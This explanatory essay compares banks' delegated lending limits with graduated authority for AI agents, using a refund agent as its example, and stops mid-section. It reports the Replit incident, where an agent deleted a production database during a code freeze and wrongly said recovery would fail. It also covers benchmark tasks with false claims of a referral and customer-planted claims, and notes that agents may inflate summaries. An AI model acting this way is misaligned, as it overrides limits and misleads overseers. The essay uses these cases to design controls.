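# Granting AI agents graduated authority the way banks delegate lending limits

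## Delegated lending authority and the proposal to copy it for AI agents

Delegated lending authority is a bank employee's power to approve loans without asking anyone else. It usually covers loans up to a set limit, which the bank can later raise or lower, and larger loans go to someone more senior. Companies now face a similar decision about how much authority to give AI systems that make payments and change records for them. Several papers from 2026 propose giving these systems a little authority at first and more as they produce good results, much as a bank might treat a new loan officer.

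*Authority, Information, and Credit Terms* (Bellucci, Borisov and Zazzaro, 2023) describes how a medium-sized regional bank in Italy divided lending decisions between its branches and headquarters. In 2004, a loan officer at any branch could approve a credit line of up to €150,000 for a small business, which could draw on the money as needed. If an owner asked for, say, €120,000, the officer collected the accounts, checked the documents, judged the risk and set the terms. If an owner asked for €200,000, the officer did the same groundwork and then sent the file to headquarters, where senior managers decided.

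An online shop might treat an AI agent the same way, letting it pay refunds of up to $100 on its own. If a customer wants $60 back for a lamp that arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks it against the shop's return rules and pays. If another customer wants $400 back for a coffee machine, the agent makes the same checks but hands the request to a member of staff, who decides. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, now offers customer service departments AI agents that handle refund requests, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

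The €150,000 and the $100 are authority limits. An authority limit is the largest or riskiest action that a person or an AI agent may take without someone else's approval. Passing a decision above the limit to a higher approver is called a referral. The delegator is the person or organisation that grants the authority and bears the result, here the bank and the shop. The delegator still bears the result when software makes the decision, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise places accountability with the organisation that delegates authority to an AI agent.

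A loan officer is the bank employee who deals directly with borrowers (some banks say account officer or relationship manager). The main risk of a loan is default, a borrower's failure to repay as agreed. Late payment, or delinquency, often comes first, which makes it useful to researchers.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within some environment. The agent acts through tools, such as software for opening a web page or, in the shop's case, issuing a refund. The paper defines autonomy as how far an agent's developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement, and treats this as a choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a simple one can run unattended on a narrow job.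 The shop can therefore change the $100 limit without changing the agent's abilities.

### Why banks delegate

The most obvious reason to delegate lending authority is speed. In 2005 the Italian bank doubled the limit to €300,000 at five of its branches, as part of a reorganisation meant to cut internal layers and speed up decisions.

Delegating small loans also frees senior staff for more valuable work. In *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, Skrastins and Vig (2019) studied a large Indian bank with roughly 2,000 branches, where loans above a branch's limit go to a regional, zonal or central office. They point out that when a branch gains the authority to approve larger loans, the offices above it have more time for business development and risk management. They could not measure what this was worth to the bank as a whole. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund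 requests a day, 900 of them for $100 or less, and a member of staff needs five minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes about 83 hours a day, while reviewing only the 100 requests above the $100 limit takes a little over eight.

Economists who study banking separate hard information from soft. Hard information can be recorded and checked as numbers, such as a borrower's income, debts and payment history. Soft information consists of judgements that are difficult to record or verify, such as whether the borrower is honest. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, describe a continuum between the two and add that writing down a number does not by itself make information hard. A loan officer can score a borrower's honesty as a 3, but the score is of little use to headquarters unless everyone there means the same thing by a 3. The officer may also not know in advance which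 observation will matter. For example, a remark from a visit two years ago may become relevant only when the owner applies for a bigger loan. For these reasons, the person who collects soft information often makes the lending decision too.

If that is right, a bank loses some information as well as time with each referral. Bellucci and colleagues looked for this effect in collateral, the property or other assets that a bank can seize if the borrower defaults. They compared 48 credit lines that a higher limit had returned from headquarters to the branches with 220 lines of similar size that stayed with headquarters because their branches' limit had not changed. Between 2004 and 2006, the share with collateral rose from 40% to 50% among the returned lines and from 34% to 58% among the others, so the increase was about 14 percentage points smaller under local control. The difference was larger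 where the borrower had a long relationship with the bank or was close to the branch, which fits the idea that officers who know a borrower well need less security. But a lax officer would also ask for less collateral, so the finding alone does not show that the branches lent better.

Skrastins and Vig studied loans small enough for the lowest level of branch management to approve, and what happened to them when the bank added a layer by putting a more senior manager at the head of the branch. Compared with other branches in the same district and quarter, new lending of this kind fell by 9.9%, delinquencies rose by 30% and returns fell by 15%. But the branch made more of the larger loans, which it could now approve without the regional office, and gathered more information on them. Both results fit the view that information is lost as it moves up a hierarchy.

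Loan officers also seem to put more effort into assessing borrowers when they have more authority. José María Liberti found in *Initiative, Incentives, and Soft Information* that officers at one financial institution worked harder to produce and use soft information once they had more authority and less oversight. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2010) found a similar effect at a large state-owned bank in China, where many banks delegated lending decisions in 2002 and 2003. After the reforms, the bank's internal assessments of borrowers influenced loan terms more, relative to public information. The reforms also made individual decision-makers more accountable, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from authority alone.

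Speed and staff time matter for the refund agent as they do in a bank, but local knowledge matters much less. The order record, the delivery scan and the customer's earlier refunds are all hard information, and a reviewer can read the full conversation with the customer. A bank's headquarters has no such transcript of an officer's ten years of visits. When the AI agent refers a case, the shop mostly loses time, so the evidence that delegation improves loans is weak support for expecting it to improve refunds.

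### What banks risk

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, warns its examiners in *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) that individual lending authority can create undue credit risk when a lender's ethics, knowledge or experience are inadequate for that authority. Even a competent officer can misread soft information. *Making Sense of Soft Information*, a study of a large federal credit union whose officers had considerable authority over lending, considered the possibility that officers' biases distort their judgement of such information and lead to worse loans.

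Officers can also be biased towards approving loans, because they have to find borrowers as well as judge them. *Loan origination under soft- and hard-information lending* (Inderst, 2008) models this conflict. In the model, a bank has to reward officers for finding business, and the reward tempts them to approve applications they should refuse. This bias doesn't require collusion with borrowers, and it appears even under the pay scheme that is best for the bank.

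Discretion lets loan officers use what they know, but it also lets dishonest officers sell approvals. Some officers do collude, and the OCC's examples of loan fraud include bribes, kickbacks and fictitious loans. Skrastins and Vig found that the extra layer of management had significantly weaker effects in Indian states where more people reported paying bribes for banking services.

The refund agent faces similar dangers. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests AI agents on company tasks. In one task, the agent has to act on the right one of two similar customer accounts. In another, the customer has written on the support ticket that a staff member promised a discount and a full refund. If the agent believes the comment, it pays the customer based on the customer's own claim.

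Another task closely resembles the shop's arrangement. The AI agent may offer a small goodwill credit, but a larger refund needs approval from the finance department. A customer without that approval demands far more than the limit allows. The agent would be wrong to promise the refund, or to tell the customer that finance has the request when nobody has sent it. In the second case, no money is paid and the agent stays within its limit, but the referral that the limit depends on has not happened.

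### The proposal and its premises

Under the proposal, the delegator starts an AI agent with a low limit and builds a track record of each decision the agent makes and how it turned out. The delegator raises the limit when the results are good, under conditions it states beforehand (a promotion rule), and lowers the limit when they are bad.

The shop could start the refund agent with a $100 limit and check each month how many refunds went to customers who were entitled to them. It might raise the limit to $200 after several good months, and after a bad one lower it to $50 or have staff approve every refund until someone has found the fault. Published versions of this scheme differ. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation before a promotion, but makes demotion automatic. In *Soei* (2026), coding agents earn and lose autonomy based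 on measured results. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would allow standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks based on, for example, a reputation score.

A bank's lending limit works alongside other controls. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that organisations trust insiders with authority subject to controls such as supervision, separation of duties, professional obligations, pay and the risk of losing their job or reputation. Software can reproduce some of these, for instance by requiring a second party's approval to keep duties separate. But an AI agent has no career to protect, and a company cannot assume that it will recognise an unusual case and hold back as an experienced employee would.

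Shajari still favours authority that grows and shrinks with the evidence, under a ceiling that the delegator sets. That authority may need to shrink even when the AI agent has not changed. For example, a trading system that passed its tests in calm markets may need a lower limit during a severe disruption. Similarly, the refund agent's good results in an ordinary month may not justify its limit in the week after a product recall.

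Copying the limit therefore means copying, or replacing, whatever makes it work in a bank. The proposal needs seven premises:

1. The delegator can write authority down as a limit, and that limit bounds the loss that the AI agent can cause.
2. Review of the cases above the limit leads to better decisions than the AI agent would make alone.
3. The decision-maker has reasons to decide well, and someone answers for the result.
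4. Past results predict how the AI agent will act in future.
5. The promotion rule does not merely reward patience, meaning good conduct that lasts only until the limit goes up.
6. Nobody can stay below the limit by cutting a large action into several small ones.
7. The delegator can withdraw authority in time to prevent serious loss.

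## What an authority limit specifies and how it is set

Banks set out lending authority in their lending policies. According to the OCC's July 2026 handbook, a policy usually states who may approve loans, change their terms or grant exceptions, and sets an approval limit for each approver. The limit can be a sum of money or a percentage of the bank's capital, the owners' funds that absorb its losses. At a bank with $50 million of capital, a 1% limit would let an officer approve loans of up to $500,000. If losses reduced the bank's capital, the dollar limit would fall too.

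The proposal's first premise is that a delegator can write authority down as a limit and that the limit then bounds the loss. For a single loan, both parts are nearly true. The bank can hardly lose more than the amount it lent, the unpaid interest and the cost of trying to collect, so a limit on the loan's size also limits the loss. Many of an AI agent's actions involve no sum that limits the loss in this way. An agent that deletes customer records, or sends them to the wrong person, can cause a large loss without spending any money, so its limit has to cover more than an amount. Bank policies are a useful guide because they also consider more than the size of the loan.

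### Who may approve a loan

A bank can give lending authority to one person, to several people jointly or to a committee. An officer with individual authority decides quickly, and everyone knows who made the decision, but the bank depends on that one person. A committee pools its members' knowledge and reinforces the bank's shared attitudes to lending and risk, but it is slower and can leave nobody clearly responsible for a bad loan.

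Joint and laddered authority combine elements of individual and committee authority. With joint authority, a loan officer and a branch manager might both have to sign. With laddered authority, the officer might approve loans of up to $150,000, a regional manager up to $500,000 and a committee anything larger. Small loans are then approved as quickly as under individual authority, and only the largest wait for the committee.

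A loan within an officer's dollar limit can still need a higher approver because it departs from policy, or because of the borrower's history or the loan's risk rating, which is the bank's grade for how likely the loan is to be repaid. In the example above, a $90,000 loan is well within the officer's limit but might go to the regional manager if the business missed payments last year. The board of directors generally approves any commercial loan large enough to harm the bank's financial condition if the borrower defaults.

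The OCC doesn't recommend one of these arrangements over another, but it notes that an independent approver, such as a senior credit officer whose main goal is credit quality, can make the process more objective. That matters most where loan officers earn more by lending more.

The shop could build a similar ladder, with the refund agent at the bottom, customer service staff approving refunds up to $500 and the finance department approving anything larger. A $60 refund would go straight to customer service staff if the return period had ended or if the customer had already made several claims that month.

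### Separation of duties

A loan officer who can approve a loan normally can't pay it out, and a bank might also bar the officer from making the accounting entries. Dividing a task so that no one person controls all of it is called separation of duties, and the OCC regards it as particularly important in lending. The people who pay out and record loans typically work outside the lending department and don't report to its managers. An officer who approves a loan to an invented borrower then needs someone else to release the money, and can't hide the loan in the accounts.

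The OCC notes that banks have suffered losses this control could have prevented. It also accepts that a small bank may not have enough staff for full separation, in which case examiners look for other controls, such as checks that detect a problem afterwards.

In the shop, the refund agent could decide on the refund while a separate payment system pays it. The agent would send the order number, the amount and the reason. The payment system would check that the order exists, that the customer paid at least that much and that nobody has refunded it already. The agent must not be able to edit the order records. Otherwise, it could change the recorded price of a lamp from $60 to $95, and the payment system could approve a refund larger than what the customer paid.

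### When software approves the loan

Banks have let software approve loans for years, especially car loans, credit cards and small business loans. The software tests each application against rules, such as those on credit standards, loan amount and pricing, and returns one of four results: auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve or recommended decline. The two automatic results settle the application, while staff generally assess applications with a recommended result by hand.

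Most decisions on unsecured loans, which have no collateral, are automatic. The rules mainly concern the applicant's payment record, income and requested amount, which are all hard information. Secured loans usually get some manual review, partly because someone has to assess the collateral's value. So whether software can decide alone depends on the kind of information involved as well as the amount.

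Managers generally prefer to send as many applications as possible through the automatic routes because they cost less, so the OCC calls the criteria at each decision point extremely important. It expects the appropriate level of management to approve the criteria and each approval to be documented in a clear audit trail.

The same four results would suit the refund agent. It could refund $60 for a lamp when the courier has recorded the damage, and refuse a claim on an order that doesn't exist. It could recommend refunding $400 for a coffee machine that arrived in pieces, and recommend refusing a claim that conflicts with the delivery scan. The last result is easy to overlook, but a limit that covers only payments leaves the agent free to refuse any claim, and a wrongly refused customer may never come back.

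A bank's approval rules work on set fields in an application, whereas an AI agent also reads whatever the customer writes and may treat a claim as a fact. The shop can reduce this risk by using the agent to collect the evidence and fixed rules to choose between the four results.

### What exceptions reveal about a limit

Banks sometimes approve loans that break their own policies. For example, a bank might lend to a sound business whose debts are slightly above the permitted level if the officer records a justification and someone with the right authority approves the loan. The OCC tells examiners not to criticise a loan solely because it breaks the bank's policy.

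Examiners pay attention to how many exceptions a bank makes to its lending policy. If there are many, the bank may be taking more risk than it wants, or the policy may be too strict, in which case relaxing it could bring in business without adding much risk. A bank can find out how much risk the exceptions carry by comparing how loans with and without them turn out.

Having no exceptions at all is also a warning sign, because the policy may be so generous or vague that nothing counts as one. The OCC gives the example of a policy that allows loans to businesses with a "reasonable" operating history without defining the word. A loan to a two-year-old business looks ordinary under that policy, but would show up as an exception if the policy required three profitable years.

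Exceptions that are harmless individually can also be risky together, so banks commonly limit the total to a percentage of loans and capital. Some track exceptions by loan officer.

Suppose the shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. If staff approve 300 late refunds a month, either the period is too short or the staff are too generous. If the rule instead allows refunds "within a reasonable time", the agent can treat a refund on a 90-day-old order as routine and record no exception. Vague wording is probably riskier for an AI agent than for an employee, because customers can argue with the agent about what is reasonable and tell each other which arguments work. The agent should also be unable to grant exceptions, since it could then exempt itself from its own limit.

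### How high the limit should be

Bank policy shows what a limit can contain, but not how to choose the number. Economists have worked on that problem since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmström began the research that includes *On The Theory of Delegation*. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) explains that discretion lets a decision-maker use their knowledge, but also lets a biased one push the decision in a direction the delegator doesn't want.

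In the simplest version, every case has a right action *x*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The decision-maker knows *x*, but the delegator doesn't. The decision-maker always wants to go too far by the same amount, the bias *b*, and so prefers the action *x* + *b*. The delegator's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and *x*, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The delegator can't pay or punish the decision-maker, but can forbid any action above a cap, *c*.

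There are two possibilities in each case:

- If *x* + *b* is no higher than the cap, the decision-maker chooses *x* + *b* and the loss is *b*².
- If *x* + *b* is above the cap, the decision-maker chooses *c* and the loss is (*c* − *x*)².

Averaging over all values of *x* gives the expected loss:

L(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + *b*³/3 + (1 − *c*)³/3

The first term comes from the cases below the cap and the other two from the cases where the cap applies. As the cap rises, the expected loss changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)². The loss is smallest where this rate is zero, at *c* = 1 − *b*.

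The formula works for a bias of up to 1/2. At that point the cap is also 1/2, and the decision-maker always chooses 1/2. With any larger bias, the delegator does best to fix the action at 1/2.

| | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cap | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Share of cases where the cap applies | 20% | 60% |
| Expected loss without a cap | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Expected loss with the best cap | 0.0087 | 0.054 |
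| Expected loss if the action is always 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With the small bias, the cap reduces the expected loss by only 13%. With the larger bias of 0.3, it reduces the loss by 40% and makes delegation better than a fixed action of 1/2, whereas delegation without a cap is worse. Suppose the right refund in the shop is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. An agent biased toward paying $10 too much should have a cap of $90, and one biased toward paying $30 too much should have a cap of $70.

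The decision-maker in this model always knows the right action, yet the best cap still falls as the bias grows. A test of skill is therefore not enough to set a limit. A refund agent might calculate the correct amount every time and still pay more, perhaps because its training rewarded it for pleasing customers.

The model leaves out referral to a higher approver. A customer who is owed $95 gets $70 because nobody considers cases above the cap. A bank or shop would refer that case, so the best limit also depends on how much the approver's time costs and how good the approver's decisions are.

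#### When a single cap is not the best rule

Holmström proved that a single unbroken range of permitted actions is best under the assumptions above. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) showed that, in a more general setting, a single range is still best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

The answer can change when the decision-maker has to work to learn the facts. Ball and Gao found that the delegator may then want to forbid the action the decision-maker would choose without doing the work. Suppose the refund agent tends to give $20 to anyone who complains, without looking up the order. Forbidding refunds of about $20 would make that shortcut less attractive. But the shop could more easily have the payment system reject any refund for an order the agent hasn't looked up.

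#### When the delegator does not know the bias

A more serious problem with an AI agent is that nobody knows *b*, the agent's bias. The classic models assume that the delegator knows this bias, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) criticises as unrealistic for AI systems.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same model to AI agents whose bias is uncertain. The best cap is then one minus the square root of the average squared bias, as long as no possible bias is higher than the cap. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the average squared bias is 0.05, its square root is about 0.22, and the best cap is about 0.78. If the bias were known to be exactly 0.2, the best cap would be 0.80. Greater uncertainty lowers the cap further. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average is still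 0.2, but the best cap is about 0.72. A delegator thus has a reason to give a lower limit to an agent it understands less well, even if it expects the same bias on average.

In the model, setting limits based on what an agent says about its own bias does no better than a single cap, because a biased agent can give whichever answer gets it the looser limit.

A good test score justifies a higher limit only if the more capable AI agents are also less biased, and a delegator may not know whether they are. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hide an ability during a test but can't fake one it lacks. If the more capable agents are less biased, the delegator can use test results to set limits and do as well as if it knew each agent's ability and bias. If they are more biased, the tests don't help, and the delegator does best to give every agent the same limit.

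The formula also requires the delegator to know how often each kind of case comes up. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a delegator who doesn't know this and wants to minimize the worst possible loss. It finds that no fixed set of permitted actions does better than full discretion when the bias is at most 1/2. In the example of *b* = 0.3, the decision-maker chooses 0.3 when the right action is 0, with or without a cap of 0.7, so the loss is 0.09 either way. The cap lowers the average loss but not the worst loss.

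A delegator can reduce its worst expected loss by choosing the permitted actions at random. In one example with a bias of 1/2, the loss falls from 1/4 to 3/16. But the shop would have trouble explaining to customers that their refunds depended on chance. It also has years of past orders, so it has a fair idea of what claims to expect, at least until something like a product recall changes them.

No shop can measure an agent's bias to one decimal place, so the theory can't produce the $100 figure. But it does support setting a lower limit for an agent that tends to overpay or whose bias is unclear, however well it performs in tests.

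### A limit for the refund agent

A usable limit for the refund agent would have at least six parts. The figures in the table are only examples.

| Part of the limit | Example | Loss it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per action | $100 per order | One large mistaken refund |
| Total per period | $45,000 a day | Many small mistaken refunds |
| Reversibility | $150 if paid as store credit | Money the shop can't get back |
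| Type of counterparty | $50 for accounts less than a month old | Claims from people the shop knows little about |
| Tools | Refunds and store credit only | Losses by other routes, such as discount codes |
| Expiry | 90 days, or any change to the AI model | Authority based on outdated evidence |

A cap on each refund does little to limit the total loss. At 900 refunds a day, an agent that stayed within its $100 limit could still pay out $90,000. If the average valid refund is $40, the shop needs about $36,000 a day, so a daily cap of $45,000 leaves room for a busy day and halves the largest possible loss. The daily cap has to cover payments by all copies of the agent combined. Bank policies typically combine limits in the same way, with limits on each approver, on the bank's total loans, and on its lending to any one sector.

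Reversibility matters because it gives the shop time to correct a mistake. The shop can cancel store credit until the customer spends it, but it would struggle to recover money it has sent to the customer's card. *Separating Capability from Permission* warns that reversibility depends heavily on the application. If a coding agent changes files in a system that stores every earlier version, someone can restore the old version, but there may be no way to undo a command that an agent sends to a chemical plant.

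The type of counterparty matters for the same reason a borrower's history matters to a bank. Unlike new accounts, long-standing customers have a record that the shop can check.

The limit on tools helps keep the agent from getting around the limit on refunds. If the shop lets the agent issue discount codes and doesn't count them toward the refund limit, the agent can give away $500 without making a refund. It is safer to give a new tool a limit of zero until someone decides what the agent may do with it.

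The OCC's description of bank lending includes no exact equivalent of an expiry date, but bank boards typically review lending policies every year or when something important changes. An AI agent can change much faster, since its developer may replace the underlying model overnight. The shop also needs a rule for refunds still in progress when the limit expires.

### Authority, capability, access and autonomy

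An AI agent's authority is distinct from its capability, autonomy, and technical access (what its tools and passwords let it do), though they are easy to confuse. The refund agent is authorized to pay only up to $100, even though it might be capable of judging a $400 claim and its password might let it pay out $1,000.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on an agent's tools. An AI agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unattended. They define five levels of autonomy by the role of the user:

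1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for an important action.
5. As an observer, the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene.

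The refund agent is at the fourth level because staff become involved only when it refers a case. An agent that could pay $10,000 before asking anyone would be at the same level. The autonomy level therefore specifies who is involved but not how much is at stake, so the shop needs to set both.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays at or below that level. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would then run its own tests. The certificate would apply only to one combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment. If the developer changed any of these, it would have to renew the certificate, although a small change might need only a quick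 review.

This is stricter than the way a bank treats a loan officer's limit, because an officer who moves to a new desk or starts using new software is still the same person, while a refund agent with a new model may behave quite differently under the same name. The shop shouldn't assume that the old limit still suits the agent.

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by researchers at ExxonMobil, puts capability and permission on separate five-level scales. Reviewers first assess what a system can do, which sets the highest level of autonomy they can consider. They then check the risk at that level and, if it is too high, move down until it is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the system.

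The paper describes two systems that operate one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could carry out whole repairs unsupervised, but a person approves the important steps because a bad repair can corrupt other data that depends on it. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could take some actions under supervision but is only allowed to give advice, because its answers are hard to check independently and nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well.

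In both cases, the level is lower partly because of the damage a mistake could do. The data system may still act under supervision, partly because its repairs are reversible and people can check its results independently. Restricting a capable system is consistent with the bank's practice of sending a risky loan to a higher approver even when the officer is competent to judge it. The paper doesn't compare results at different permission levels, so it can't show that the company chose the right ones.

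### Instructions and enforced limits

The shop could put the $100 limit in the agent's written instructions or build it into the payment system. An instruction works only if the model follows it. With the limit built in, the payment system would reject a $400 refund whatever the agent tried to do.

A July 2025 incident at Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software for customers, illustrates the difference. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business network SaaStr, was using the agent during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his company's entire database (SFist, 2025). The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page describes it as a live production database, meaning the one the working product relies on. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this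 was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

The code freeze had removed the agent's authority to make changes but not its technical access. According to Tom's Hardware, Masad said that Replit had begun to separate development databases from production databases automatically, "to prevent this categorically". An agent working on the development copy would then have no route to the live data, even if it ignored its instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and added a planning-only mode for the agent.

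The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the earlier data would not work, but Lemkin recovered it manually. If a limit depends on whether an action can be reversed, the shop should determine that itself rather than rely on the agent's opinion.

Enforcing a limit outside the model resembles separation of duties in a bank, where the officer who approves a loan can't release the money. The shop shouldn't depend on the instruction to cap its losses, but the instruction is still useful because it tells the refund agent to refer a $400 claim instead of repeatedly trying to pay it.

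Even an enforced limit covers only what the payment system can check. The system can compare an amount with $100, add up the day's payments and look up the age of an account. It can't detect that an $80 refund is going to the wrong customer when two customers have similar names and qualifying orders. It also can't stop the agent from promising a customer $400 in conversation, which would force the shop to either pay or break the promise.

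## What review above the limit adds

The proposal's second premise is that, above the limit, review leads to better decisions than the AI agent would make alone. If it doesn't, the shop is paying staff for reviews that delay customers' refunds without improving the decisions.

Banks send their riskier loans to review, which makes it hard to test whether review reduces defaults. At one large European bank, 3.18% of the mortgages that needed a second approval defaulted within two years, against 2.81% of those that loan officers could approve alone. The second approval might have had no effect, or it might have prevented a much larger difference. To find out, researchers need to compare loans that differ only in whether they got a second approval.

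### A bank that moved its review threshold

Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, found such loans among 76,372 mortgage applications that the bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. A loan officer entered details of the borrower, the loan and the home, and the bank's software calculated a credit rating and a loan-to-value ratio. The rating ran from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and was based on hard information. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a percentage of the home's value, so a €190,000 loan on a €200,000 flat has a ratio of 95%.

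Together, these numbers determined whether the officer could approve the loan or needed a risk manager's approval. In May 2009 the bank tightened the rule:

| Loan-to-value ratio | Ratings that needed approval before May 2009 | Ratings that needed approval from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 72% | None | None |
| 72% to 90% | None | 8 |
| 90% to 100% | None | 6, 7 and 8 |
| Above 100% | All | All |

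The bank refused applicants with a rating of 9 or worse, who made up less than 1% of the total. The ratio could exceed 100% because the bank sometimes financed taxes and the broker's fee as well as the home. The limit depended only on risk, not on the size of the loan.

The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They read the documents on screen, asked the loan officer questions by email or phone, and usually decided within a day or two. They earned a fixed salary and took the blame if too many loans defaulted, while loan officers earned more by lending more. Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw, and an unwritten commitment to accept a certain share discouraged them from refusing too many.

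In one of Berg's examples, a risk manager refused a loan because the application counted the rent from another flat twice. Another refused a couple who wanted to buy an old house and hadn't allowed for the cost of renovating it. But a young couple on fixed-term contracts got €500,000 with no savings. The risk manager had asked for their CVs, which showed excellent degrees and suggested that they would go on earning well.

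Berg measured the effect of review in two ways, and the default rates for loans with a ratio of 90% to 100% illustrate both. A loan counted as a default if, within two years, a payment was 90 days late or the bank thought the borrower was unlikely to pay.

| | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating 5 (no review in either period) | 9.36% | 4.36% |
| Rating 6 (review from May 2009) | 14.15% | 2.54% |

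The first method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed over time. Defaults fell in both rows, partly because the economy improved, but they fell by 53% among the loans that nobody reviewed and by 82% among those that risk managers had begun to review. Across all the ratings and ratios that the new rule affected, Berg estimates that review reduced the odds of default by almost 60%. (The odds are the chance of defaulting divided by the chance of not defaulting, so when defaults are rare, a fall in the odds is nearly the same as a fall in the default rate.) The two groups had followed similar trends before May 2009, and the drop came suddenly when the rule changed.

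The second method, a regression discontinuity design, compares loans just on either side of the threshold. Before May 2009, borrowers with a rating of 6 defaulted slightly more often than those with a 5, as expected. Afterwards they defaulted less often. Berg estimates that review reduced the odds of default at this threshold by 66%, or about 2.8 percentage points. Some loan officers changed the details they had entered to get below the threshold. When Berg used their original entries instead, the estimate shrank only slightly but became less precise.

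Reviewers who approved 80% of applications could halve the default rate because the applicants they refused were much more likely to default than those they approved. Suppose 1,000 applicants need approval and 50 of them (5%) would default. If the risk managers refuse 200 applicants and 2.5% of the remaining 800 default, that is 20 defaults. The other 30 people who would have defaulted are among the 200 refused, or 15% of that group. The risk managers have caught most of the bad loans, but they have also refused 170 people who would have repaid.

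Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a default costs. If 15% of a group default over two years, about 7.5% default each year. The bank expected to recover roughly 69% of the money lent on defaulted loans, so it would lose about 2.3% of all the money lent to the group each year, against a profit margin of about 1%. Berg also gives 15% as the default rate of the refused loans, but the formula behind that estimate assumes that a third of applications failed and gives 10%. At 10%, the yearly loss would still be about 1.5%, so refusing these loans probably made sense.

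#### Experienced loan officers

Berg also considered whether review worked only because risk managers had more experience than loan officers. If so, review should have helped inexperienced officers most. Berg counted the applications each officer had handled in the past 12 months and split the officers into two groups at the median. Review reduced defaults by about the same proportion in both groups.

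This suggests that a bank shouldn't exempt officers from review just because they have handled a lot of loans. An experienced officer still earns more by approving more. A shop likewise shouldn't exempt a refund agent just because it has processed 100,000 claims. If the agent tends to overpay, it may have overpaid on many of them.

The result is uncertain. By a rough calculation from Berg's figures, review could have reduced the odds of default on experienced officers' loans by as little as a tenth or as much as four-fifths. Berg also measured experience by how many applications an officer had handled, not by how the loans turned out. An officer whose loans rarely default may still deserve a higher limit, but Berg didn't test that.

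Berg's explanation is that the two sides had opposed incentives. It draws on the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, who argued that an organisation can decide better when two people each argue one side of a case, as prosecution and defence lawyers do in court. The study supports this view but can't separate the effect of opposed incentives from the effect of a second reading, because the risk manager provided both. A second reader with the same incentives as the loan officer might also have noticed the double-counted rent.

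### What review costs

Review can change what the person being reviewed reports. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) studied 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. The banks all used the same software, which scored a firm's accounts and payment history. The loan officer then answered seven questions about, for example, the quality of the firm's management, and the software combined everything into a rating from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). The loan officer could override this rating if they gave a reason. In 77% of cases, a credit officer had to approve the result and could correct it, and loan officers knew in advance which cases these were.

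Loan officers proposed better ratings when they expected a review, by about 0.2 of a step on average, as if one client in five had been rated one step higher. Credit officers undid some of this increase by reversing about one in six of the overrides, but they barely reacted to generous answers to the seven questions.

Experienced loan officers seem to have known this. They inflated ratings as much as less experienced colleagues did, but more through the seven answers and less through overrides.

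The corrections didn't improve the ratings. Two of the banks kept default records, which covered 3,889 ratings and 161 defaults. When a loan officer rated a client more highly than the accounts alone would justify, that client was less likely to default. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relation to default, which suggests that the loan officers knew the clients better than their reviewers did.

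A weakness of the evidence on inflation is that most of the six banks each reviewed either nearly all of their ratings or almost none, so other policies at those banks could explain some of the difference. At the only bank with many reviewed and many unreviewed ratings, the estimated inflation was about half as large and could have been due to chance, once Brown and colleagues allowed for the officers' experience.

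The findings also changed between versions. *Aspects of Stability in the Financial Sector* (Schaller, 2013), a dissertation that includes an earlier study of the same question, reported that loan officers gave more positive ratings if reviewers had often corrected them in the past. In the 2015 paper, a correction to an officer's previous rating made no difference to the next one. The tests may measure different things, since an officer could learn from repeated corrections and ignore a single one. It is therefore unclear whether correcting people makes them exaggerate more. In both versions, officers proposed more positive ratings under review, and review didn't make the rating process more accurate.

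An AI agent could exaggerate in a similar way. If the refund agent was trained to resolve complaints, it may overstate the customer's evidence when it has to refer a $400 claim and writes the summary for the reviewer. The reviewer therefore needs to see the order record and the customer's photographs as well as the summary.

#### Distance between the reviewer and the facts

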